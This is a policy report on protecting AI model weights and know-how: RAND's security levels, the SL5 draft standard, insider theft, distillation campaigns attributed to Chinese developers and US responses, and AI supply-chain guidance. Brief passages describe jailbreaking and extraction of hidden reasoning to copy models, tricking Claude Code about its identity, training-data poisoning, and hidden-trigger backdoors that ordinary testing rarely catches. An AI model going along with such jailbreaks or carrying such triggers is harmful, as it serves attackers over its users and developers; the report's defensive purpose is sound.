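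BIS could still have tried to restrict the publishing of model weights, but it decided that the benefits of open models outweighed the risks for now. Small companies and independent researchers can adapt such models without the developer's permission, and safety researchers can examine them directly. BIS also observed that no known open-weight model had yet been trained with more than 10^26 operations, and that the best ones were weaker than the best closed models. It promised to keep monitoring the risks.

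Two further exemptions followed from this decision. Developers could fine-tune a published model with up to 2 × 10^25 operations, and sometimes more, without making the result subject to the control. BIS also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open one, since no one would have reason to steal them. A Chinese company could therefore have freed American closed models from the control by publishing a more powerful open one.

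Publishing model weights undermines a policy meant to slow rivals more than theft does, because it gives every rival a working copy at once. A thief gets one model and risks being caught.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including government security staff and employees of leading AI companies, to find out what it would take to protect weights. It identified 38 "attack vectors", or ways for an attacker to get closer to the weights, in nine categories. Some are ordinary computer crime, such as exploiting outdated software or misusing a stolen password. Others involve bribing an employee, tampering with a supplier's product or breaking into a building. RAND found real examples of the vast majority of the 38 vectors.

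The experts then rated each attack's feasibility from 1 to 5 for each of five classes of attacker. RAND matched a security level to each class, from SL1 to SL5. Each security measure belongs to the lowest level at which the attack it prevents becomes feasible.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
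| SL2 | Professional opportunist | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicate or insider | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state agency on a routine operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Top state agency on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

SL1 is roughly the security of an average technology company, which updates its software and controls who can log in. SL2 applies good corporate practice thoroughly. At SL3 the developer must also guard against its own staff. It keeps the weights on a few closely monitored systems, reduces the number of people who can access them, and lets everyone else run the model through an interface that prevents copying.

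SL4 requires stronger isolation, hardware that protects the weights while the model runs, and closer checks on suppliers and staff. SL5 requires networks with no outside connection and physical limits on how fast data can leave.

Moving from SL3 to SL4 requires new kinds of defence as well as stronger ones. Eight of the 38 attack vectors are probably infeasible for amateurs, criminals and ordinary insiders but feasible for states, so a company could stop every criminal and still have no defence against these eight. Some of them involve intercepting information that never crosses the company's network.

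The ratings average the experts' opinions, which differed most about the strongest attackers. RAND suspects it underestimated these attackers, because most state operations never become public and a state that has already built its tools can reuse them with little extra effort. RAND also assumed that attackers would be foreign and work in secret. Weights are much harder to protect in a country whose own intelligence services can use state power against a data centre, which is another reason to limit copies abroad.

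### The SL5 standard

RAND's levels describe what a secure developer would look like, but engineers cannot build from them directly. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., 2026) begins to turn the highest level into detailed requirements. The first draft was published in March 2026 for a nonprofit task force that includes security staff from leading AI developers. Its 43 controls add to NIST SP 800-53, the catalogue behind the Diffusion Rule's data-centre standards, so organisations that already follow the catalogue can see what they would have to change.

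The draft places the weights in "weight enclaves", isolated parts of a larger network that itself has no outside connection. Each enclave must be in a single building. Only tested and digitally signed code may run inside it, and two people must approve sensitive operations.

Hardware also limits how fast data can leave the enclave, even if every other defence fails. The draft does not set a figure. If the limit were 10 kilobytes per second, copying a two-terabyte model would take more than six years:

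2,000,000,000,000 bytes ÷ 10,000 bytes per second = 200,000,000 seconds ≈ 6.3 years

Ten kilobytes hold about 1,700 words of plain text, which is enough for a research team to read the model's answers as fast as it likes, but not enough for millions of customers. The draft is mainly for a developer whose models do much of its research, which makes its best model worth more inside the company than on sale. A developer that also wants to sell access to that model must keep another copy under weaker protection.

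The authors began with whatever takes longest to prepare, because they want developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. Some of it cannot be added in six months:

- **Buildings:** The rooms follow a US intelligence standard for handling secret information. They need continuous walls, floors and ceilings, shielding against escaping radio signals, and entrances with two interlocking doors. Windows are forbidden unless safety codes require them. It is far easier to design all this into a data centre than to rebuild one that is already running.
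- **Chips:** An AI chip should keep its memory closed to the computer that hosts it, encrypt what it sends to other chips, and refuse unsigned code. The manufacturer has to include these features before it finalises the design. Nvidia's Blackwell chips do some of this, but they rely partly on the host computer's processor, and Nvidia does not promise protection against physical attack.
- **Staff:** The developer must vet people, train them and monitor them for years. The authors doubt that a private company can do this well enough without government help.

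The chip requirements could also help enforce export controls. A chip that keeps a secret key safe from someone with physical access can prove to its owner what software it is running and sign the replies that a location check relies on. But chips on a network with no outside connection cannot reply to a distant server, so any such site abroad would need in-person inspections. Under the draft, an inspector without the highest clearance would need an escort throughout.

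It is unclear whether encrypted long-distance links can withstand attacks by a leading state. If they cannot, developers would have to move large amounts of data between enclaves on physical drives, which would make it hard to train one model across several sites. Developers also have no reliable way to detect training data that an attacker has doctored.

### How secure the companies are

There is little public evidence of which level each company has reached, and most of it is judgement or self-description. The SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, an undated project page, states that current best practice among leading developers falls short of SL5 and that developers will probably automate AI research before they reach that level. The group exists to promote SL5, but the draft standard supports the claim about current practice, because nobody can fully comply by buying the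 chips on the market if those chips lack some of the required features.

Anthropic has given one of the fuller accounts of how a developer protects its weights. In May 2025 it announced stronger protections, including limits on outgoing data and a requirement that two people approve access. It said these measures were aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers, which is close to the purpose of SL3. The announcement was not an independent assessment against RAND's scale, however.

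The leading developers were probably around SL2 or SL3 in 2026. That would stop most criminals but not a leading state that made one company's weights a priority. Security surely varies between companies, and a company may guard its newest model much better than its older ones.

### Research know-how

Algorithmic insights are harder to protect than weights because they are scattered through code, documents, messages and people's memories, while weights are a large file that a company can keep in a few places. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's framework to cover these insights. It lists 44 attack vectors and defines five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, for the same five classes of attacker.

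Stolen research insights, such as a better training method, weaken chip controls by letting a rival do more with the chips it has. The benefit extends to every model the rival trains until the method is superseded, whereas stolen weights provide one model, which goes out of date. The study's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which improves a model using people's ratings of its answers. A rival that had stolen this technique before its publication could have used it to improve all its own models.

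A thief who lacks the chips, data or engineers to use an idea could still sell it to someone who has them. But the advantage may be brief, because other developers often make the same discovery within weeks or months, and some ideas become obvious to outsiders as soon as a product that uses them goes on sale.

The value of an insight is not a guide to how easy it is to protect. A custom training system may have tens of thousands of lines of code, which take some effort to steal. But the transformer, the design behind most modern language models, can be described so briefly that someone could have leaked it in an overheard phone call.

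People matter more than hacking in the theft of research know-how. In one study, 20 experts rated the use of human sources as highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs. These sources include employees who take bribes and employees who say too much at a conference or a party. A company can encrypt its files and still lose an idea this way. The sample is small, and the ratings do not measure how often such leaks happen.

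### The cost of compartmentalisation

The study's main remedy is compartmentalisation, which limits each person and system to the know-how their task requires. A leak then reveals less, and fewer people can reconstruct the whole.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think most leading developers may already follow much of ISL1 and ISL2, which consist of ordinary good practice. ISL3, which a normal company can probably manage, adds formal rules on which information is sensitive, separate network zones, supplier checks and a programme to detect disloyal staff.

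At the next two levels, researchers would work in isolated and shielded rooms, undergo vetting to government standards, and accept limits on travel and communication. Some of this may be impossible without government involvement. Protecting know-how at these levels probably disrupts research more than protecting weights does, because the restrictions apply to people and conversations instead of one set of files. A developer may therefore choose strong protection for its weights and much less for its ideas.

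Research suffers in less visible ways too. A team that does not know about another team's failed experiment may repeat it, and an engineer who sees only part of a system may miss a fault in the whole. The SL5 draft bans interactive coding inside weight enclaves, so a researcher studying a model's inner workings would have to get every version of their code through testing before running it there.

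Compartmentalisation slows the developer's research as well as its rival's. Suppose a company is eight months ahead and its restrictions slow research by 10%, so it loses a little over a month of progress each year. If a complete leak would erase most of its lead, the restrictions are worthwhile only if such a leak is likely. Nobody has good figures for either the slowdown or the risk. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues do not recommend a single level of restriction for every company, and leave each to decide which insights are worth protecting this way.

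### Theft by insiders

The clearest known case of AI know-how going to China involved an employee with legitimate access. Linwei Ding, a Chinese national, was a software engineer at Google. Starting in May 2022, he copied thousands of pages of confidential material to a personal cloud account while secretly working with technology companies in China, one of which he founded. According to prosecutors, another employee scanned Ding's badge at a Google building to make him appear to be at work while he was in China.

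In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Ding of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven counts of economic espionage, which is stealing trade secrets to benefit a foreign government. The files were descriptions of Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of them work together, not model weights. They therefore concerned the computing power that export controls are meant to deny China.

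The case shows the limits of relying on prosecution. The verdict came more than three and a half years after the copying began, and a court cannot take back any design knowledge a competitor has gained. Prosecutors also have much less evidence when an employee remembers an idea and never copies a file.

American companies also accuse departing employees of stealing secrets for domestic rivals. In August 2025 xAI sued a former engineer, alleging the theft of confidential information about its Grok models before a move to OpenAI. Such a dispute raises no export question if the information stays with Americans in the United States, but the defences against this kind of theft are the same as those against foreign theft.

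Trade-secret law gives companies another reason to follow security guidance. Information counts as a trade secret only if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. A developer that lets every employee read its training methods may find it harder to prove in court that they were trade secrets.

### Foreign-born researchers

The Ding case strengthened calls to restrict foreign staff, but American AI depends on them. The think tank MacroPolo found that about 38% of leading AI researchers working at American institutions in 2022 had taken their first degree in China, slightly more than had taken it in the United States. A developer that excluded these researchers would lose a large part of its talent. Many of them might take their experience to jobs in China, which is short of such people.

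Supporters of restrictions are right to worry that a foreign government can pressure even a loyal employee by threatening relatives at home. RAND lists extortion among the ways to reach a company's weights, and its experts generally agreed that insiders are a serious risk. But the same category includes bribery, which also works on citizens, so a company that screened only foreigners would miss citizens who had been bribed.

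Export law can restrict insiders' access to sensitive technology, because giving controlled technology to a foreign employee can count as a deemed export. BIS chose not to use this restriction for model weights. Under 4E091, companies based in the United States or its partner countries could give staff of any nationality access to weights without a deemed-export licence. BIS thus accepted some risk of insider theft to let those companies keep their researchers.

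The SL5 draft sorts staff into five sensitivity levels based on what they can access, from ordinary employees to the few who have custody of the weights. People at the third level must report foreign contacts, those at the fourth must also give notice of travel, and those at the fifth accept restrictions after their employment ends. The same rules would be more burdensome for a Chinese-born researcher with family in Shanghai than for a colleague from Ohio.

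Thiergart and colleagues have not settled how to screen people who are not US citizens to an equivalent standard. A private company can use only records it may lawfully obtain, and it may have little way to check someone's childhood, university or early jobs in another country. Privacy laws in California and Illinois could also restrict how closely it monitors all staff. A company can sometimes withhold controlled technology from an engineer on a visa, but it has much less freedom to treat a naturalised American as a risk for having been born in China, because US employment law generally forbids discrimination by national origin.

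## Copying models through their public interfaces

A rival that cannot steal a model's weights may still be able to copy some of its abilities by training its own model on the original's answers, a method called distillation. Export law does little to prevent this, because no general export rule limits what customers do with a model's answers. Developers have mostly had to protect themselves by choosing their customers and setting terms of service.

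### How distillation works

Engineers call the stronger model the teacher and the model that learns from it the student. A typical project has four steps:

1. The developer writes prompts that cover the skill it wants, such as finding faults in computer code.
2. It sends the prompts to the teacher and stores the answers, preferably with the reasoning behind them.
3. It discards bad answers, for example by running the code or checking a mathematical result.
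4. It trains the student on the rest.

In the last step the student predicts the teacher's answer one token at a time. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce a penalty on each token:

penalty = −ln(probability the student gave to the teacher's token)

If the student gives that token a probability of 10%, the penalty is about 2.3. If training raises the probability to 80%, the penalty falls to about 0.2. After thousands of examples, the student tends to answer new questions of the same kind much as the teacher would.

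A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, carried in NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, includes a small example from November 2024. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with another OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B.

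The teacher can also grade answers that the student writes, and the student learns to write answers that earn better grades. This is a form of reinforcement learning, and it doesn't require the student to copy the teacher's wording. Anthropic alleged in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that DeepSeek had used Claude as a grader in this way.

### What a copy gains and what it lacks

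Reasoning ability transfers well from one model to another through training examples. In its January 2025 paper on the R1 model, DeepSeek compared two ways of improving the same mid-sized Qwen model. Reinforcement learning alone brought it to 47% on a 2024 mathematics competition for American school students. Training it on examples from R1, DeepSeek's own larger model, brought it to about 73%.

Copying a model this way can take very little data. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained a Qwen model on 1,000 questions, each with reasoning generated by one of Google's Gemini models. Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, and the resulting model outscored an early version of OpenAI's o1 on competition mathematics.

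Such small datasets work because the student already has general abilities from pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from trillions of tokens of text. Distillation mainly helps with post-training, which refines how the model handles particular tasks. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution drew this distinction in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), adding that limits on rented computing power hurt pretraining more.

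A copier's questions also cover only part of what the original model can do. Reuters concluded that distillation cannot reproduce a leading model's full capabilities or remove the need for advanced chips. DeepSeek concluded in its paper that progress beyond the best existing models may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning. The Shanghai researchers warned that developers who rely too much on distillation could be left waiting for other companies' breakthroughs.

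Anthropic argues that illicit copies are unlikely to keep the original model's protections against misuse. This is plausible because the copier chooses which answers to train on and has little use for refusals, but the copier could add its own safeguards.

### Why chip controls make copying more attractive

In distillation, the teacher's provider supplies the computing power for the hardest part. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the method appeals to developers short of chips because they can reuse the result of one expensive query. The teacher solves a difficult problem once, and the student can train on the solution many times. Without a teacher, the student may have to attempt the problem repeatedly, and the failed attempts also use chip time.

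The answers are cheap. Suppose a developer collects 16 million answers of 2,000 tokens each, at $15 per million tokens:

16,000,000 × 2,000 = 32 billion tokens

32,000 million tokens × $15 per million = $480,000

DeepSeek pretrained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, so 32 billion tokens would be about 0.2% as much. Half a million dollars' worth of answers could improve a model's coding considerably, but the developer would still have to pretrain the model or start from one that someone else had published.

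Anthropic argues that distillation strengthens the case for chip controls, because large-scale copying itself requires advanced chips. This is true when a developer trains a large student model on billions of tokens. But a developer that wants one narrow skill may need very few chips, as *s1* showed, so chip controls probably encourage distillation more than they restrict it.

### The developers' reports

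In February 2026 OpenAI sent a memo on distillation to the House committee on China, as Mahmood described in his testimony. According to The Next Web, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distilling its models. On 23 February Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude:

| Developer | Exchanges | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
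| MiniMax | over 13 million | coding, use of software tools |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | multi-step tasks, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, vision |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading, inoffensive answers to politically sensitive questions |

DeepSeek, the best known of the three, accounted for only about 1% of the exchanges. The average account had fewer than 700 exchanges, and many honest business customers probably have more.

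Anthropic said it had traced some accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It also said it caught MiniMax while the copying was still going on, and that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. These details make the accusation more credible, but Anthropic did not publish the underlying records, and it competes with the companies it accused.

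None of the three should have had access, because Anthropic does not sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. The policy resembles the headquarters rule for chips, but Anthropic imposed it on itself and has to enforce it without a government's powers. The copiers went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copiers' requests with those of unrelated customers.

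By September 2026 Anthropic was reporting nearly 200 million exchanges, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The increase could reflect more copying, better detection or both.

### The White House memorandum

On 23 April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, sent federal departments a memorandum on "adversarial distillation". According to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* (2026), the memorandum's main allegation was that foreign entities, mostly based in China, were extracting capabilities from American models on an industrial scale. They allegedly used proxy accounts and jailbreaking, prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions.

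Kratsios promised that the government would share intelligence with AI companies, work on best practices, and look for ways to hold foreign actors accountable, as Defense One (2026) reported. The memorandum imposed no penalties. According to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026), Kratsios acknowledged that the copies do not match the full capabilities of the originals, though the makers of the copies can sell them for less.

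The accusations then became more specific. A State Department cable named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax (TechRadar, *Extraction and distillation*). In July a White House official accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Claude Fable to build its Kimi K3 model (Johnson, 2026, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*).

US officials also raised the matter privately at a meeting with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July. Reuters reports that the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and was open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments.

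### The advisory of 8 September 2026

The government's most detailed account is the joint advisory AA26-251A, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The three agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate research technique. They object to its scale, and to Chinese companies getting access in breach of the providers' terms. They allege that six companies have taken billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024:

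| Company | Period | Alleged copying |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | late 2024 to mid-2025 | reasoning, legal work, writing and multi-step tasks, for R1 and V3 |
| Moonshot AI | since at least mid-2025 | GPT-4o data for Kimi K2 and "significant" Claude Fable 5 data for Kimi K3 |
| Alibaba | late 2025 | software engineering, customer-service dialogue and image creation, for its Qwen models |
| MiniMax | late 2025 | reasoning and software engineering from Claude and Gemini, for M2 |
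| StepFun | late 2025 to early 2026 | coding and multi-step tasks from Claude and GPT models, for Step 4 |
| Z.AI | by mid-2026 | billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, for reasoning |

The agencies conclude that distillation is the core of these companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement". They also say MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to develop its own software, and tried to trick the tool into believing it was a MiniMax product.

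Many people had cited DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million as evidence that chip controls were failing. The agencies call the figure misleading because it leaves out the true cost of data acquired through distillation, but they don't estimate that cost. DeepSeek had never presented the figure as the full cost of the model. In its V3 paper, it multiplied about 2.8 million hours of chip time by a rental price of $2 an hour, and said that the result excluded earlier research and experiments.

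Some details in the advisory are inconsistent. The agencies list twelve American models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But DeepSeek first released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, and Claude 3.7, which is on the list, came out that February, so it could have contributed only to later versions. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 could not have contributed in the stated period, because they came out in August and September 2025. The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI released as an open-weight model. These problems do not disprove the general accusation, but they are a reason not to rely on the advisory for who copied what and when.

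The agencies write that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", a weaker claim than that the government ordered or paid for the copying. The documents that Reuters reviewed fit the weaker claim. Eight Chinese agencies published a policy in January 2026 that encourages distillation for industrial uses, but Chinese government documents do not tell companies to distil American models.

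### Three recommendations, and their costs

This advisory is the clearest case of cybersecurity agencies issuing guidance in order to slow a rival. In MeriTalk's *CISA, NSA, FBI Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Targeting US Models*, CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, urges companies to guard against campaigns that "threaten to close the gap in advancements made by American companies". The security guidance of 2024 and March 2026, by contrast, was meant to protect organisations from attackers. The advisory is voluntary, like the agencies' other guidance.

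**Detecting abnormal accounts and usage.** The agencies advise companies to look for accounts that run day and night without human pauses and new subscriptions that reach their maximum use immediately. They also advise looking for groups of accounts that act in coordination and single subscriptions with as much traffic as a whole company. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) adds that the agencies want stronger identity checks on customers, much like those data centres now make on companies that rent chips.

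Honest customers can look the same. A company that has automated its customer service also runs at all hours, and a software firm may start at full volume on its first day. Even an accurate detector would flag many of them, because copiers are rare. Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts, of which 20,000 belong to copiers. Its detector catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest:

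copiers flagged: 20,000 × 0.95 = 19,000

other customers flagged: 9,980,000 × 0.005 = 49,900

About 72% of the flagged accounts would belong to ordinary customers. A provider can reduce that share by flagging only accounts that show several signs of copying, but it will then miss more copiers.

Resellers make detection harder still, because the provider sees the reseller's accounts and may not know who is behind a given request. If the provider closes all of those accounts, it also cuts off the reseller's other customers, and the copier can get access another way. The agencies say that Chinese companies already spread their requests over several providers and switch automatically when one blocks them.

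**Subtly altering answers.** A provider that suspects copying can keep serving the account but make the answers less useful as training data. Some suggested methods, such as varying the style or reaching a correct answer by a different line of reasoning, would do an honest customer little harm. Others would make the service worse, such as limiting how deeply the model reasons or sending the account to a weaker model without telling the customer.

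Secrecy is useful against a copier, who would otherwise open a new account as soon as the old one was blocked. But an engineer flagged by mistake would keep paying for a strong model while unknowingly using a weaker one, and so wouldn't know to complain. If the engineer's company found out, it might reasonably accuse the provider of breach of contract.

Safety researchers are especially likely to be mistaken for copiers because they often send thousands of similar prompts automatically. If a provider gave them altered answers without telling them, they would publish wrong results about the model. The agencies therefore say that providers should tell safety researchers and outside evaluators about such changes, though this works only for researchers the provider already knows.

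It is also unclear how long the method works. The agencies report that copiers run quality checks to detect such countermeasures. Copiers can easily build a check that catches wrong answers to mathematics problems. A slightly shallower explanation is harder to detect, but it also does less damage to the student model.

The agencies also suggest adding random noise to a model's outputs, using a technique called differential privacy. They accept that stronger noise can make the model less accurate for everyone. Many developers already hide their models' full reasoning and show customers only a summary or the final answer. They can do this without identifying copiers, but honest customers lose a way to check the model's work. VOA reports that OpenAI disrupted an attempt to extract this hidden reasoning and linked part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot.

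**Sharing intelligence between companies.** A copier that divides its requests among four providers may not stand out to any of them. The agencies want model developers, cloud companies and resellers to compare internet addresses, third-party services, query volumes and timing. Anthropic said other companies had sometimes seen the same actors on their platforms, which helped Anthropic identify those actors.

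Much of this information concerns customers. An IP address can identify a person, and European law generally treats it as personal data. Prompts can be far more revealing, since people ask models about their health and their employers' secrets. Companies can limit the harm by sharing technical patterns without the prompts, but they often need the prompts to tell a copier from a busy customer.

Pooling data also raises a competition concern, because the companies that would share it are rivals and the customers they want to exclude are trying to build competing models. If several leading developers agreed on whom to refuse, a small American or European start-up on the list might have no alternative supplier. Such joint refusals can violate antitrust law. It would help to have a common standard of evidence and a way to appeal, and to let each company decide for itself whether to close an account.

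### The dispute over legality

Distillation is not illegal in itself, and Western companies use it constantly. Anthropic acknowledges that leading developers routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions for customers. But developers may not have permission to distil another company's models. OpenAI's terms restrict using its models' output to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic has a similar restriction.

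Breaking those terms is mainly a matter of contract law. An American company would have to show who was behind the false accounts, and might then have to enforce a judgment in China. US copyright law offers little help because it generally protects only works with a human author. A trade-secret claim faces the problem that the provider sold the answers to the public. The strongest basis for legal action is probably the use of fake identities and methods of evading access restrictions, which also best distinguishes these campaigns from ordinary research.

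In February 2026, Fortune (2026) asked where theft ends and standard industry practice begins. American developers trained their models on books, articles and websites, often without the writers' permission, and many writers have sued them. This makes it awkward for the developers to object when others train models on their models' answers.

*China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry called the advisory groundless and without legal basis, and described distillation as a neutral technique that developers use everywhere, including in the United States. The ministry threatened "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies, according to Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026).

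Chinese developers seem less sure of their position in private. One person told Reuters they had recently asked their industry regulator where ordinary use of foreign models ends and organised collection of training data begins.

### How much distillation explains

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed and called it one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Moonshot has denied that Kimi K3's gains came from distillation and attributes them to changes in the model's architecture.

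Each side has an interest in its answer. If Chinese progress comes from copying, the chip controls look more effective and American developers look further ahead. On the day of the advisory, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, told an audience in Dallas, "The Chinese distill our models and they can never get ahead of us." Chinese companies would prefer to be credited for their own work.

The best test of whether copying matters would be to stop it, and something like that began in the autumn of 2026. The Business Times reported in November that stronger safeguards were said to have delayed Z.AI and slowed Moonshot. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cited a report by The Information that DeepSeek was struggling with American models' hidden reasoning. If these accounts are right, the copied answers mattered. But the United States restricted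 rented chips in the same month, which makes the two effects hard to separate.

How much copying contributed probably varies by company and by skill. The 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek could have helped with reasoning or grading, but they cannot account for a model pretrained on trillions of tokens. The 13 million attributed to MiniMax, which were aimed at coding and software tool use, could explain much more of that company's progress in those areas.

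### Sanctions and bills since September

The government appears not to have sanctioned any company for distillation. On 19 October 2026 the State Department announced sanctions on Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, a start-up founded by the former Google engineer Linwei Ding, who was sentenced to a year in jail in September. It also sanctioned the venture firm MiraclePlus and three affiliates for allegedly financing the start-up, which MiraclePlus denies. The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* explains that the department used a 2023 law against the theft of trade secrets. That law is better suited to cases of copied files than to distillation from answers a company has bought.

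Just Security argued in June that technical defences had not been enough and proposed escalating penalties, including placement on the Entity List and a new sanctions order. The Entity List alone would do little to stop copying, because it restricts the supply of goods, software and technology to listed companies. Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, has been on it since January 2025, and the agencies allege that the company went on to distil billions of tokens. Financial sanctions could go further by forbidding American companies to deal with a developer at all, though they might make little difference to copiers who already hide behind resellers.

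Two bills are before Congress. Lawmakers introduced one, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, on 15 April 2026. It had not passed by 15 November, when *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) urged Congress to adopt it and called for Entity List action against the Chinese developers.

The AI Cyber Defense Act, introduced on 22 October by one Republican and one Democrat, takes a milder approach. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards* reports that NIST would work with industry to define a distillation attack and write voluntary standards for detecting and preventing one. With an agreed definition, companies would have a firmer basis for closing accounts, and honest customers would know what they may do. But the bill sets no deadline for writing the standards, and gives NIST up to a year to publish them once they are written.

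## Supply-chain guidance for organisations that buy or build AI

Organisations that buy AI products, or build their own from other people's data, models and software, depend on parts that could be faulty or malicious. This is true even of the majority, which have no leading model for a rival to steal or copy. "Artificial intelligence and machine learning: Supply chain risks and mitigations", published by agencies from eight countries on 6 March 2026, addresses this risk. Australia led the work, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security. NCSC-NZ and the other partners joined a version that expanded an earlier Australian text, adding advice on quarantining outside data and testing models.

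The agencies divide the supply chain into data, models, software, hardware and outside services. For most risks, they give a question that a buyer can ask a supplier, such as how it ensures that nobody has tampered with its training data.

### Data and models

The main deliberate threat to data is poisoning, in which an attacker changes the training data so that the model learns something harmful. For example, adding thousands of fraudulent emails labelled "harmless" to a spam filter's training set could teach the filter to let that kind of fraud through. The changes are hard to find in a large dataset, especially if the attacker made them before the publisher released it.

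The agencies advise organisations to use reputable sources, keep new data on an isolated system until they have tested it, and check where it came from and who has changed it since. Tools that record every change to a dataset from its creation are still in development. For now, most buyers can check only that nobody altered the data after publication.

Model files can be dangerous because some common formats can hold program code as well as weights, and the code runs when someone loads the model. Attackers upload such files to model-sharing sites, and NCSC-NZ cites 2025 research that found the files were still getting past the sites' security checks. Organisations can avoid this risk by using a format that holds only weights and cannot run code. This rarely has significant drawbacks, so it probably offers the most benefit for the effort of all the measures.

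A hidden trigger is harder to deal with. A model with one behaves normally until its input contains a particular phrase or pattern, and then does what the attacker wants. The agencies recommend testing a model before use and regularly afterwards, and watching its inputs and outputs for anything unusual. But ordinary tests are unlikely to include the trigger. Suppose it would turn up by chance in one prompt in a million, and an organisation tests 10,000 prompts:

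chance of finding it = 1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^10,000 ≈ 1%

An organisation can also give the same task to several separately trained models and investigate where they disagree, but this too reveals a trigger only if the task contains it. Fine-tuning a model or removing some of its weights may disrupt malicious content that no one has found, though the model often performs somewhat worse afterwards.

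### Software, hardware and outside services

An AI system relies on many software libraries, which in turn rely on others. In 2024 attackers compromised a published AI library, and people who installed it also installed a program that mined cryptocurrency. Other attackers give malicious packages names that are easy to mistake for those of popular packages.

The agencies therefore want organisations to keep a software bill of materials, a list of every component and its version. When someone discovers a flaw in a library, the organisation can look up which of its systems use that library. An AI bill of materials similarly lists models and datasets, along with training sources and known limitations. These documents are still new, and they depend on suppliers honestly reporting what they used.

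AI chips add their own drivers and firmware, which attackers can exploit like any other code. The main measures are signed firmware and verified boot, which limit a device to code that its maker has approved. A signature shows who approved the code, so it does not protect against a dishonest maker or someone who has stolen the maker's signing key. The agencies also recommend managing the hardware over a separate network with its own logins.

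An organisation that uses an outside AI service takes on the weaknesses of the provider and its suppliers. The agencies advise assessing the provider's security practices and record before signing, and monitoring them afterwards. The contract can forbid the provider to train on the customer's data, give the customer a right to audit, and set out who is responsible for what. A small customer may struggle to get such terms from a large cloud company.

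### An example: downloading an open-weight model

Suppose an insurance company wants to sort claims letters with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese developer Z.AI released in June 2026. If it follows the guidance, it will do roughly the following:

1. It enters the model in its AI bill of materials, with the version, the developer and owner, the training data and the known limitations.
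2. It chooses a weights-only file and downloads it to an isolated machine.
3. It scans the file for malicious content and checks its hash.
4. It tests the model on old letters for which it knows the right answers, and on letters that contain hidden instructions.
5. It adds that exact version to a register of approved models. A new version has to pass the same tests.
6. It gives the system only the permissions it needs to sort letters, and monitors what goes in and comes out.

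The company will make little progress on the training data in the first step. *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, an article in Tom's Hardware, describes a September 2026 report by Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, which counted 16 notable open releases and found that none came with the full data recipe.

The hash in the third step is a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file. SHA-256, a common method, gives 64 characters for a file of any size, and changing a single weight produces a completely different result. The insurer calculates the hash of its copy and compares it with the one Z.AI published. If they match, the insurer can be practically certain that its copy is identical to the file Z.AI published.

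This assumes the published hash is genuine. An attacker who controls the download page could replace both the file and the hash, so the insurer should get the hash from another source or check a digital signature. A third party's compressed copy will have a different hash from the original, and matching that hash shows only that the file is what the third party published.

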